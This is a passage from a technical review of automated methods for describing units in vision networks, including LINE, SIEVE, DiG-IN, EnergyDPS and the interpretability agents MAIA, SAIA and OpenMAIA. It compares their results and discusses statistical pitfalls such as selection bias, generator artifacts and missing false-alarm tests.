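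In the published record for one unit in a ResNet50 trained on Places365, for example, the scoreboard started with "pool table" at 0.88, "dumbbell" at 0.72 and "barbell" at 0.62. In the third round, the model proposed "weightlifting", which got the highest score, 1.46. Its later proposals included "iron" (0.23) and "weighted axis" (0.16), and the summary, "table-based exercise", scored 0.66. In three of the ten rounds, the model proposed concepts that were already on the scoreboard, because the list of forbidden answers contains only its own earlier proposals.

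The search did not show why a pool table activates this unit. The network classifies scenes, so the unit may respond to the kind of room where people play pool or lift weights. Pictures of an empty gym and of weightlifting on a beach would test this.

The winning label came from the language model for 25% of units on average and from the starting list of class names for the rest. Over a 20-round search, scores improved quickly until about the fifth round and hardly at all after the fifteenth. Starting from only 10% of the class names lowered the AUC by at most 0.06. *LINE*'s lead over CLIP-Dissect, INVERT and Describe-and-Dissect on 100 units per network was statistically significant in every comparison except the mean activation difference against CLIP-Dissect in a ResNet18 trained on Places365 (p = 0.15).

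LINE is better at narrowing a description than at broadening or splitting it. For one unit of a ResNet18, images of a washer and of a gong gave nearly equal activations, 6.79 and 6.77. The language model's summary, which was about metal objects, scored only 1.21. Roundness is probably a better guess than metal, since a gong, a metal washer and the door of a washing machine are all round. LINE returns only the highest-scoring candidate, so it described the unit as "washer".

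LINE labelled one ResNet50 unit "geyser" (score 3.77), with "oxygen mask" second (2.90). Both scores are above 2.23, the 99th percentile of the unit's activation on photographs. The unit may have two triggers or respond to something both pictures contain, such as white vapour. The paper acknowledges that the search can follow one direction and neglect others, so a researcher who uses LINE should read the whole scoreboard and test the leading concepts separately.

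### Several hypotheses for each unit

The pipeline of Ji and colleagues, SIEVE, splits the description before testing it. It has three stages.

For each unit, the program divides the 99th percentile of its activations on photographs by the median. It skips the unit if the ratio is below 10, which suggests that the unit has no clear preference. For example, it keeps a unit with a 99th percentile of 3.0 and a median of 0.2, a ratio of 15, but skips one with 0.9 and 0.3, a ratio of 3. For each remaining unit, the program takes the 20 images that activate it most.

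**Hypothesize.** The program crops each image to the region with the highest activation and groups similar crops. It chooses the number of groups that makes the groups most compact and distinct. CLIP then picks the two best-fitting concepts for each group from a fixed list.

In the verify step, Stable Diffusion generates images of each concept, and the program discards every concept with a below-average activation rate (the share of its images that activate the unit above its top-1% threshold).

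Ji and colleagues tested the units just before the output layer in a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, and in a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. In the ResNet-18, their method's average activation rate was 84.4%, compared with 56.9% for CLIP-Dissect using the same list of 3,000 words and 53.1% for Describe-and-Dissect. Their method led by a similar margin in the ResNet-50. There, removing the selection stage lowered the rate from 86.3% to 77.9%, and removing the grouping lowered it to 81.5%. Cut-offs for the ratio between 4 and 12 gave similar results.

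Skipping the units without a clear preference raises the average by itself, so a comparison with other methods is fair only if they describe the same units. The cut-off for concepts is relative to the rates of the other concepts. If four concepts had rates of 95%, 96%, 97% and 98%, the rule would discard the first two, and if all four were wrong, it would still keep those with the highest rates. A cut-off based on the rates that random concepts reach would be more meaningful.

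When SIEVE rejects a concept for a unit, such as "small round beards", it doesn't use that failure to write a better description. LINE does use its scores to revise its descriptions, but it starts from class names and builds on whichever concept has scored highest so far. Grouping the photographs as SIEVE does, and then running a separate LINE search for each group, would let LINE revise each group's description.

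The method also depends on what the generator can produce. For a ResNet-18 trained on satellite images, the activation rate was 75.5%, about nine points lower than for the network trained on Places365. The generated images differed visibly from real satellite images in perspective and texture.

### Letting the unit steer the generator

LINE and SIEVE can test only the concepts that a program proposes. If a unit also responds to something that nobody has named, no prompt will include it. In *DiG-IN*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023) point out that finding the right prompt for a unit is as hard as finding out what the unit responds to. They use the unit's activation to guide the search instead.

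Their method uses a version of Stable Diffusion in which all the randomness lies in the starting noise, so this noise and the numbers that encode the prompt completely determine the picture. A program generates a picture, measures the unit's activation, and calculates how to change the noise and the encoding to raise it. After 15 rounds, the encoding may no longer correspond to any sentence. A vision-language model lists the objects in the unit's top-activating images, and the search starts with the object whose generated pictures activate the unit most.

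Four units in the last layer of an ImageNet classifier responded to some kind of water. The search produced a different kind of water for each unit, and the pictures made for one unit did not strongly activate the other three, so "water" would be too broad a description for any of them.

The same search can start from a real photograph. Augustin and colleagues studied a unit that matters for recognising fiddler crabs, but that earlier research had marked as responding to something other than the crab. Raising the unit's activation made the sand around a crab more prominent, and lowering it removed the sand, while the crab barely changed. The classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" changed greatly with the unit's activation. A researcher who had described the unit as "crab" would have had no reason to edit the sand.

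Some methods adjust only the prompt. *DEXTER* (2025) optimises a text prompt for Stable Diffusion so that the pictures activate chosen units. The result is readable, but the search can reach only pictures that a prompt can produce. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this an information bottleneck and argue that it matters most for hidden units whose preferences are hard to put into words.

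Zhou and colleagues steer the diffusion process directly. At each denoising step, their method, EnergyDPS, estimates the finished picture, calculates how to change it to raise the activation, and shifts the process slightly in that direction. The aim is to draw pictures from the distribution

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · a(x))

where p(x) is the probability that the generator would produce picture x anyway, a(x) is the activation and β sets the strength of the steering. At β = 0 the pictures are ordinary. At β = 1, a picture whose activation is 2 higher than another's becomes about 7.4 times more likely relative to it (e²). Of all distributions with the same average activation, this one stays closest to p. So the method looks for typical pictures that activate the unit, whereas activation maximisation looks for the single most extreme one.

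The researchers tested EnergyDPS on 100 features found in the vision model DINOv3 with a relative of the sparse autoencoder. They compared it with MACO, which optimises the picture itself, and DiffExplainer, which optimises the encoding of a prompt, and tuned all three to reach similar activations. Without knowing which method had made the pictures, four people and two AI models rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of four pictures showed a shared concept. The people gave EnergyDPS 2.92 on average, DiffExplainer 1.95 and MACO 1.92. These ratings measure how clear the pictures look, and the researchers did not test whether the concepts that the raters saw predict the features' activations on photographs.

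### Triggers that no photograph contains

Like activation maximisation, a search guided by the unit can produce patterns people can't see. A diffusion model makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Bender and colleagues, who developed the counterfactual method SCE, argue that a search restricted to realistic pictures can still exploit local quirks of a network that reveal little about its general behaviour.

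Augustin and colleagues reduce the risk by cutting 16 random crops from each picture, adding noise to them and averaging over them. In their example of a classifier's output, the changes proposed this way were concentrated on the bird in the picture, whereas without this step they were scattered.

Zhou and colleagues warn that a generator trained on photographs may steer the search towards plausible scenes, causing it to miss unnatural patterns that the network relies on.

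Another problem is that searching with both the unit and its description will tend to find pictures that seem to confirm the description. In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues steered pictures by a feature's activation and by how well they fitted a fixed caption. As the fit rose from 4 to 41, the activation stayed between 16 and 18, but the content of the pictures changed completely.

A single search also tends to find only one trigger, as in the *DiG-IN* results. A researcher can find others by starting searches from several different objects. SCE's method of blocking each new search from making the same changes as previous ones could also help.

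The best check is to look for the trigger in photographs. Augustin and colleagues did this for errors of a CLIP classifier. Their search had produced images of stone bridges that CLIP labeled "steel arch bridge" and spoons on wooden tables that it labeled "wooden spoon". They then searched LAION-5B, a very large set of web images, for similar photographs and found many that confirmed both errors. They found only a few for a third error, a bar in outer space labeled "space bar". For a fourth, waffles labeled "waffle iron", the classifier that was supposed to get them right sometimes made the same mistake. If a steered picture activates a unit far more strongly than any photograph does, and photographs of its apparent content don't activate the unit, the trigger probably doesn't belong in the description.

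### When the search and the score share a generator

A description chosen over others because its generated images activated the unit will usually do well on more images from the same generator, for two reasons that need different remedies.

The first is luck, which matters because the search picks the highest of many noisy scores. LINE scores up to 21 concepts per unit, with five images each. If the activations for one concept's images have a standard deviation of 1.0, each score has a standard error of about 0.45 (1.0/√5). If all 21 concepts were equally good, the top score would still be about 0.85 too high on average, because the highest of 21 random errors is on average 1.9 standard errors above zero. Scoring the concepts on new images removes this bias. For one unit of a ResNet50, LINE chose "organ" with a score of 3.55, just ahead of "gong" with 3.26. On CoSy's new images, "organ"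 had an AUC of 0.52 and "gong" 0.97. The prompt template may also have contributed, since "organ" can mean an instrument or a body part.

The second reason is that the unit may respond to something the generator tends to add or exaggerate. Generating images from new seeds doesn't help, because they show the same tendencies. LINE performed almost as well when it searched with FLUX.1 instead, so such tendencies probably explain little of its lead.

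The ten rounds of search mainly improved the scores on generated images. The language model's proposals raised the average AUC from 0.90 to 0.95, but on photographs they raised the correlation between the activations and how well each photograph fits the description only from 0.045 to 0.047. In three of the six networks, the starting concepts did better on this correlation. For the networks trained on ImageNet, the correlation was measured on the same photographs from which LINE had picked its starting concepts.

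Ji and colleagues' experiments allow a similar comparison on output units, whose correct descriptions are known. In the ResNet-50, SIEVE's activation rate on hidden units was about 1.5 times that of CLIP-Dissect, but on output units the average similarity between the description and the true class name was 0.791 for SIEVE and 0.787 for CLIP-Dissect. CLIP-Dissect was slightly ahead in the ResNet-18, and SIEVE had a clear lead only in the vision transformer (0.786 against 0.754). Without its verification stage, SIEVE's similarity in the ResNet-50 fell from 0.791 to 0.766. Using generated images to reject concepts therefore seems to remove some wrong descriptions, though far fewer than one would expect from the activation rates.

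The table uses invented scores for three candidate descriptions of one unit to show how to separate the two problems. It gives the unit's average activation on images of each concept.

| Description | Images used in the search | New images, same generator | New images, second generator | Held-out photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "wheel" | 5.2 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| "dinner plate" | 5.3 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
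| "chrome sculpture" | 5.6 | 5.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

The search would have chosen "chrome sculpture". The score for "dinner plate" drops on new images, so its earlier score was luck. The score for "chrome sculpture" is raised by a tendency of the first generator, and this shows up only when the images come from a different generator.

The photographs should cover the whole range of activations. A researcher can set some aside before the search, divide the range of their activations into ten equal parts, and draw ten photographs from each. A person who doesn't know the activations then marks the ones that show the concept. If nine of ten in the top part show a wheel but only one of ten in the part below does, "wheel" describes the unit's extreme responses and misses most of the others. The photographs that activate the unit without showing a wheel can help the researcher revise the description.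 Once used this way, they are no longer held out, so the revised description needs a fresh set.

The researcher should also fix the number of attempts in advance and report it, because an unlimited search can continue until some concept scores well. The report should list every concept tried, with its score, including those from abandoned searches. Agents that choose their own experiments need the same rule, since they can try many descriptions without anyone counting.

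Finally, testing as many random concepts as the search tried shows how high an activation can come just from picking the best of many candidates. If the best of 21 random concepts usually reaches an activation of 3.0 for this unit, a winning concept at 3.2 is weak evidence for its description, even if 3.2 is higher than the unit's activation on 99% of photographs.

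## Agents that plan and run the experiments

LINE and SIEVE run the same steps for every unit. In an interpretability agent, a language model chooses each step based on the results so far. It may, for example, fetch photographs first and then generate pictures or edit one. This is useful because different units need different tests. But when the same model proposes a description, designs the test and interprets the result, it can easily favour its own description.

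### MAIA

Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, built what they believe to be the first agent of this kind that works with images. They call it MAIA. Its core is GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts pictures as well as text. MAIA writes short Python programs, and an interpreter runs them and returns the output. The programs can call these tools:

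| Tool | What it returns |
|---|---|
| Activation readout | The unit's activation on each image, and a copy of the image with only the most activating region left bright |
| Top-activating images | The 15 ImageNet validation photographs with the highest activations |
| Image generation | Pictures made from prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
| Image editing | A picture and its edited version, made with InstructPix2Pix |
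| Image description | A text on what the bright regions show or have in common |
| Log | The images and activations from earlier steps |

A separate copy of GPT-4V, with no record of the earlier experiments, describes the images. This is meant to limit confirmation bias, because the current hypothesis can't influence the descriptions.

A run goes like this:

1. The researcher gives MAIA the documentation of the tools and a task, such as describing unit 122 in layer 4 of a ResNet-152.
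2. MAIA writes a first program, which often fetches the top-activating images.
3. The interpreter runs the program and returns the pictures and activations.
4. MAIA lists hypotheses that fit the results and writes a program to test them.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until MAIA returns a description and a short label.

In one published run, MAIA generated a bow tie on a pet and another on a child to test whether the wearer mattered. The following example uses invented activations to show how such a run could change a description. The unit's top-activating images mostly show dogs in bow ties, so "dog", "bow tie" and "dog in a bow tie" all fit. A generated dog without a bow tie gives 0.5, a dog with one gives 8.4, and a child with one gives 8.1, so only "bow tie" still fits. Replacing the bow tie with a necktie lowers the activation to 1.2, which supports that description. But if MAIA also tries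 a gift box tied with ribbon and gets 8.0, the description has to become "bows". Whether MAIA runs that last experiment depends entirely on GPT-4V.

According to its tool documentation, MAIA reads out a unit's maximum activation on each image, whereas CoSy averages over the activation map. A small bow tie in a corner can therefore produce a strong response in MAIA and a weak one in CoSy. MAIA's editing tool generates a picture from a prompt and then edits it, so tests of whether a concept is necessary usually use generated pictures, not photographs. The documented examples compare each picture with its edited version, without a control edit.

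### How well MAIA's descriptions predict activations

Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on 100 randomly chosen units in each of three networks: a ResNet-152 trained to classify images, the vision transformer DINO, and the ResNet-50 image encoder of CLIP. MILAN described the same units, and human experts described a quarter of them using the same tools as MAIA.

To compare the descriptions of a unit, Shaham and colleagues used the following procedure:

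1. GPT-4 wrote seven prompts for each description that should activate the unit strongly and seven unrelated ones. With three descriptions, this gave 42 prompts per unit.
2. A second copy of GPT-4 went through all 42 prompts for each description, and picked the seven that fit it best and the seven that fit it least.
3. DALL-E 3 generated the images, and the researchers compared the unit's average activation on the two groups.

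Pooling the prompts can expose incomplete descriptions. Suppose a unit responds to trains and to dogs, but only one of the three descriptions mentions dogs. The pool then contains pictures of dogs. When GPT-4 sorts the pool for the description "trains", it may place these pictures in the group that should give low activations, and their high activations then count against that description. If all three descriptions miss the dogs, the pool contains no dogs and the test can't reveal the omission. Shaham and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure mainly distinguishes the methods from one another.

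MAIA's descriptions led to higher activations than MILAN's in all three networks and were often about as good as the experts'. The experts worked with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and InstructPix2Pix, so the comparison doesn't show how MAIA would do against a researcher with better image tools or a camera.

Shaham and colleagues also removed or replaced tools. Removing either the generated images or the top-activating photographs made MAIA worse but didn't ruin its performance. Replacing Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DALL-E 3 improved it. They conclude that MAIA is limited more by the quality of its tools than by its ability to use them. But DALL-E 3 also made the test images, so searching with the same generator used for testing may also have helped. That advantage was small for LINE, but the MAIA experiment can't separate it from the effect of better image quality.

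### Artificial neurons with known answers

Nobody knows the correct description of a real hidden unit, so Shaham and colleagues built 85 artificial neurons whose descriptions they chose themselves. Each one combines two existing models. Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes text prompts, detects the chosen concept, and SAM, a segmentation model, outlines it. The neuron's activation is Grounding DINO's confidence that the concept is in the image. MAIA receives this number and the outlined image, as it would for a real unit.

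The neurons come in three types. The first responds to one concept, such as stripes. The second responds to either of two concepts, such as trains or instruments. The third responds to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. The concepts come from 60,000 human descriptions of units in seven trained networks, so they resemble what people describe in real units.

People recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a neuron's correct description and two candidate descriptions, and chose the better match. They preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's in 73% of comparisons and the experts' to MILAN's in 83%. They preferred MAIA's to the experts' in 53%, which Shaham and colleagues call a slight preference for MAIA. The reported 95% intervals are no wider than ±0.001. Intervals that narrow would require about a million independent judgements, and the experts described only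 about 21 of the 85 neurons, so MAIA and the experts are best seen as tied.

The artificial neurons are easier to describe than real units. A short text defines each one exactly, while a real unit may need a long description or have no good one. The artificial neurons also cover only concepts that Grounding DINO and SAM could find, which rules out many textures and abstract patterns. Real units also respond weakly to many images, as the curve detector 3b:379 in InceptionV1 does, while an artificial neuron for curves would give high values for curves and low ones for everything else.

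All three types of neuron also have a nameable concept, so an agent that always returns a confident label would do well on these 85 neurons but badly on a layer in which a third of the units have no clear meaning. A simple addition would be a few neurons that give each image a random but fixed activation. The agent's false alarm rate is the share of these neurons for which it still reports a concept.

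### Using the descriptions to repair a classifier

Shaham and colleagues also tested MAIA's descriptions in a way that doesn't depend on images generated for each description. They trained a ResNet-18 on Spawrious, a set of synthetic pictures in which each of four dog breeds usually appears against a particular background. The test pictures pair breeds and backgrounds differently, so a classifier that relies on the background fails.

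The researchers first chose the 50 most informative units in the last layer. MAIA then ran experiments on each unit and kept those that seemed to respond to one breed whatever the background. It had access only to top-activating images with the misleading pairing. The researchers then trained a new classifier on these units, using the same biased data. The table gives its accuracy on the test pictures, alongside the accuracy of classifiers trained on units chosen in other ways.

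| Choice of units | Units | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All units, original classifier | 512 | 73.1% |
| The 50 most informative | 50 | 77.9% |
| Random choice | 22 | 70.5% |
| Statistical selection on the biased data | 22 | 75.7% |
| MILAN | 23 | 78.6% |
| MILAN's procedure with GPT-4V | 23 | 69.0% |
| MAIA | 22 | 83.7% |
| Statistical selection on balanced data | 22 | 86.5% |

The most useful comparison is with GPT-4V, the same language model that MAIA uses, but here used only to read precomputed top-activating images. It did worse than a random choice on average, which suggests that MAIA's experiments made the difference. However, the test covered only one network and one set of 50 units, and the accuracy of random choices varied by about 5 percentage points, which is also the size of MAIA's lead over MILAN.

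### SAIA's self-test

MAIA stops when GPT-4V returns a description, without checking it. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) added this check in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*. Their agent, SAIA, uses the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and tools similar to MAIA's. Its editing tool accepts any image, including photographs.

SAIA also has a narrower task. It studies a classifier's score for a known concept, such as "vase", and looks for other things in the picture that raise or lower the score, such as flowers. A round works as follows:

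1. SAIA runs experiments as MAIA does and reaches a conclusion, for example that the vase score is higher when the vase holds flowers.
2. A separate language model receives the conclusion and writes ten prompts for pictures that should score high (vases with flowers) and ten for pictures that should score low (vases without them). Everything else in the prompts may vary.
3. FLUX.1-dev generates the 20 pictures, and the classifier scores them.
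4. If the average scores of the two groups are far enough apart, the run ends. Otherwise SAIA receives the pictures, their prompts and scores, and ten top-scoring photographs, and starts a new round.

In each new round, the instructions present the earlier conclusion as the hypothesis of "a fellow scientist", which may make the model more likely to reject it. A run lasts at most ten rounds, and usually two to four. If no conclusion passes, SAIA returns the one that best fitted the scores.

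In one published run, SAIA tested a teddy bear classifier and first concluded that the score depended on educational settings such as classrooms. In the self-test, the highest scores went to pictures of a child playing with the bear, whether or not the setting was educational, so SAIA narrowed its hypothesis to contact with a child. Without the self-test, the run would have ended with the first conclusion, which was plausible because classrooms often contain children.

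### The benchmark and its strength setting

To test SAIA, Li and colleagues built 130 classifiers that each depend on a known attribute. The attributes are of 18 kinds, including the object's colour or material, its state (such as an open umbrella), the setting, and the age or gender of a person in the picture. Each classifier combines Grounding DINO, which scores the object, with a second model that checks for the attribute. The classifier returns the full score if the attribute is present and a reduced score if it's missing.

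A number α between 0 and 1 sets the reduction, but the paper defines it inconsistently. According to the main text, the classifier multiplies the score by α when the attribute is missing, and a higher α means a stronger dependency. These statements conflict because a higher α reduces the score less. For example, multiplying a score of 0.80 by 0.9 gives 0.72, while multiplying it by 0.5 gives 0.40. The appendix labels α = 1 "no discount", which fits the multiplication, but it also reports that accuracy falls sharply once α exceeds 0.5, which does not fit.

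The results make sense if the classifier multiplies the score by 1 − α. A missing attribute then lowers a score of 0.80 to 0.08 at α = 0.9, which Li and colleagues call the strong setting. SAIA found the dependencies more easily there than at α = 0.5. Multiplying by α instead would give the same result at 0.5, so the doubt affects only the strong setting. Anyone who rebuilds the benchmark should check the code first.

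### What the self-test adds

Li and colleagues measured how well a description predicts a classifier's scores. They generated ten pictures that should score high according to the description and ten that should score low, and counted how often the prediction was right. The predictions became more accurate over the rounds, and the final ones were more accurate than those from MILAN's approach or from a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and language model.

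Part of that rise comes from the design. The self-test has nearly the same form as the measurement, so an agent that keeps going until its conclusion passes one set of 20 pictures will tend to do well on another. The most informative comparison is therefore with ten independent MAIA-style agents, from which the researchers kept the description with the highest predictiveness. Selecting the best of ten by the measurement itself favors this baseline, but SAIA still did better. Revising a conclusion after it fails seems to help more than starting again.

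GPT-4 also picked which of two descriptions was closer in meaning to the correct one. It picked SAIA's over those of the three rival methods in 59%, 60% and 62% of trials, where 50% would mean no preference. These rates may be fairly close to 50% because both descriptions were right in many trials. If SAIA's descriptions were clearly better for 20% of the classifiers and equal to a rival's for the rest, the rate would be 60%.

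Some of the dependencies were deliberately unusual, such as an apron classifier that prefers aprons worn by men. SAIA's descriptions predicted the scores of these classifiers less well, though they also improved with more rounds. Li and colleagues attribute the weaker predictions to expectations built into the language model. The instructions may also create expectations, because they give "white dogs" and "surfboards in a beach setting" as sample answers and the benchmark includes dependencies on white objects and on beaches. Researchers could not give such hints for a hidden unit whose behaviour is unknown.

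All 130 classifiers have a dependency, and SAIA's instructions are to reveal one. The benchmark therefore can't measure how often SAIA reports a dependency in a classifier that has none. Adding classifiers with α = 0 under the second definition, where the attribute makes no difference, would make this measurable.

### Two dependencies at once

Li and colleagues also built ten classifiers with two dependencies each. Five need both attributes for a full score, for example a bench that is wooden and on a beach. The other five need only one of the two. The table gives the number of classifiers for which each agent found both dependencies, one or neither.

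| | Both attributes needed: found both / one / neither | Either attribute enough: found both / one / neither |
|---|---|---|
| SAIA | 4 / 1 / 0 | 1 / 1 / 3 |
| MAIA-style agent | 0 / 4 / 1 | 0 / 2 / 3 |

The self-test helps when both attributes are necessary. If SAIA concludes "wooden benches", many of the pictures it expects to score high will show wooden benches in parks and gardens, and these will score low. SAIA then learns that its description is missing something.

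The same conclusion also passes the self-test when either attribute alone is enough to activate the neuron. Wooden benches score high wherever they are. Most benches in the second group are metal or stone and aren't on a beach, so they score low. If one of the ten is on a beach, it barely changes the average. Any sufficiency test has the same limitation.

Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA fails on these classifiers because it stops once it has found one attribute. That can explain only one of the four failures, since SAIA found neither attribute in the other three. Their example shows a different problem. SAIA concluded that the classifier for benches that are either wooden or on a beach preferred traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings. Such benches are often wooden, so SAIA had found something that occurs with the attribute instead of the attribute itself. Editing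 a wooden park bench into a metal one would have exposed this.

### Dependencies in CLIP and YOLOv8

SAIA also examined two widely used models. For CLIP, it used the similarity between the image and a text such as "A picture of a scientist" as the score, and reported higher scores for teachers in classrooms and for scientists in traditional laboratories. For YOLOv8, an object detector trained for driving scenes, it used the detection score, and reported higher scores for pedestrians near a crosswalk and for bikers seen from behind or at 45 degrees.

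These findings came from generated pictures, so Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with photographs that had or lacked the attribute. The table gives the average score with the attribute, then without it.

| Concept and model | Generated pictures | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, CLIP | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| Scientist, CLIP | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| Wine glass, CLIP | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
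| Biker, YOLOv8 | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| Pedestrian, YOLOv8 | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

The difference has the same sign in all ten comparisons, which Li and colleagues regard as strong support. The sizes are less consistent. On photographs, the differences grow in YOLOv8 but all shrink in CLIP, where the one for wine glasses drops from 0.06 to 0.01, which could easily be chance. The photographs of pedestrians away from crosswalks may also differ in other ways, such as showing people further from the camera or partly hidden by parked cars. If so, the crosswalk accounts for only part of the 0.42. Editing a crosswalk into or out of the same street photograph would measure its effect directly.

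SAIA identifies what the score depends on, but people have to decide whether that dependency is acceptable. Some dependencies are reasonable. For example, a classroom is good evidence that an adult in the picture is a teacher. Others are more serious, such as a car failing to detect pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

### An agent with local models

Both agents relied on commercial language models. In 2024, Shaham and colleagues found that freely available alternatives were far behind GPT-4V. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) used OpenMAIA, an open-source version of MAIA, with locally run models. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small vision-language model, did the reasoning, and two FLUX.1 models generated and edited the pictures.

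They wanted a classifier that decides from a short list of named concepts. They began with the 8,192 features of a sparse autoencoder, kept the ones the classification task needed, and had the agent name only those. The number of features kept ranged from 34 for a simple ten-class task to 447 for a set of skin lesion images.

Their instructions are more specific than MAIA's. The agent has to treat a label such as "dog" as a starting point and find out whether the feature depends on shape, texture, colour, a part of the object or the background. It can do this by recolouring a picture or cropping it to one part. It also receives a small grid showing where in the image the feature responds. After 25 rounds, the program prompts the agent for a final answer with a confidence from 0 to 100.

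Because the model is small, the top-activating photographs don't fit into its working memory along with the rest of the run, so it reasons from a written summary of the top four. If the summary omits a detail, the agent may never test it. The instructions also let the agent name a neuron without running any experiments if it considers the photographs decisive. They include two warnings not to use the dogs, cats and grass from the documentation examples in labels, probably because such examples had appeared in the answers from earlier runs.

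Stammer and colleagues show an example in which the agent labelled a feature "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", but several of the images that activate it probably show the trigger housing of a chainsaw, so something like "gripped mechanical handle" would fit better. They didn't check the names systematically, so it's unknown how many others are too specific, or whether small local models now match GPT-4V on this task.

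Newer systems for language models divide the work among several agents. *NeuronScope* (2026) criticises methods that give each neuron a single description in one pass and never test it, and instead revises its explanations according to the neuron's activations. In *Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents*, an agent proposes competing hypotheses and tests them with controlled prompts and several metrics. A vision agent could also propose and test competing hypotheses.

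### Common errors and how to catch them

An agent that suspects a neuron detects bow ties tends to generate images of bow ties, and high activations then seem to confirm its guess. Shaham and colleagues say MAIA needs human supervision because it makes mistakes such as confirmation bias and drawing conclusions from too few images. Li and colleagues found that SAIA's hypotheses for one classifier differed from each other slightly more than the correct descriptions of all 130 classifiers did. This shows that SAIA's hypotheses are varied, but an agent can list many hypotheses and still return the first.

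A better rule is that every experiment must include a picture for which two hypotheses predict different activations. For example, "bow tie" and "bow" both predict a high activation for a dog in a bow tie, but only "bow" predicts one for a gift box with a ribbon tied in a bow. Before running the program, the agent should write down the activation that each hypothesis predicts.

An agent may reject a correct hypothesis if the image generator leaves out the object being tested, such as a bow tie, because the neuron's activation will be low. MAIA's image tools often failed to produce the requested image. InstructPix2Pix left objects in place, removed the wrong one or changed too much of the image, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 struggled with prompts such as "a flagpole without a flag". Shaham and colleagues told MAIA to ask for replacements instead of removals, for example to replace a bow tie with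 a plain shirt, but some edits still failed.

Li and colleagues tested how SAIA copes when the image generator doesn't follow the prompt. They replaced half of its prompts with empty text, so the generator drew something unrelated. In 80% of these trials, SAIA noticed and either ignored the pictures or changed its approach, for example by editing a photograph instead. Subtler errors, such as a red collar on the wrong dog, are much harder to notice than an unrelated picture, so before looking at the activations, an agent should run the same prompt-adherence check that a fixed procedure does.

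A generator can also hide a dependency by drawing what people expect. Prompts for "a person wearing a tie" nearly always gave a man. If a classifier scores ties higher on men, these pictures all score high and give no evidence that gender matters. When Li and colleagues made the generator draw men more often, SAIA still found the dependency but needed more rounds.

**Stopping early.** MAIA's log includes an instruction to continue while activations remain below a threshold based on the top-activating images. This keeps MAIA from settling on a concept that hardly activates the unit, but it can stop once any concept passes the threshold. SAIA's self-test is stricter, but the search still ends after the first attribute that separates the two groups. One remedy is to require the agent, before it ends a run, to find photographs that activate the unit strongly but don't fit its description, and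 then explain them or add a second concept.

**Final tests on generated pictures.** An agent may generate a hundred pictures in a run, and the final test often uses more generated pictures. As with LINE and SIEVE, the final score should come from photographs or a different generator. SAIA may partly meet this condition, since its self-test uses FLUX.1-dev and its appendix lists DALL-E 3 for evaluation. Testing on artificial units, whose correct descriptions are known, avoids the problem entirely, but these units are simpler than real ones.

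An agent can run a different sequence of experiments each time, so running it several times on the same unit is also useful. If three runs return "bow tie", "bow" and "formal wear", their disagreement is a better guide to the label's reliability than the agent's reported confidence.

### Time and money per unit

Li and colleagues report that a ten-round run costs about $3 in language model fees and that each round takes 10 to 20 minutes on one GPU. A classifier usually needs two to four rounds, or 20 to 80 minutes. This would cost $0.60 to $1.20 if fees are proportional to the number of rounds.

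The table compares this with two fixed procedures, using the speed that Kopf and colleagues report for Stable Diffusion XL and assuming a single processor. The figures show only rough proportions because the processors and generators differ.

| Procedure | What it gives | One unit | 2,048 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSy | A score for an existing description | 12 minutes | 17 days |
| LINE, 21 concepts with five images each | A description | 25 minutes | 36 days |
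| SAIA, two to four rounds | A description and its self-test | 20 to 80 minutes | 28 to 114 days, plus $1,200 to $2,500 |

An agent can therefore use about as much processor time as LINE, or three times as much, and the fees are modest. Human time is harder to estimate. Shaham and colleagues say that MAIA needs supervision to catch its mistakes, and a person may take ten minutes to read a log with dozens of pictures. At that rate, 2,048 units would take about 340 hours.

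So it makes sense to run agents on a few units that matter. For this reason, Stammer and colleagues chose their features before naming them. At SAIA's speed, naming 34 features would take 11 to 45 hours on one processor, while naming all 8,192 would take four to fifteen months. Another option is to score every unit with a fixed procedure and give the agent only those with conflicting results, such as a high AUC on generated images and a low one on photographs.
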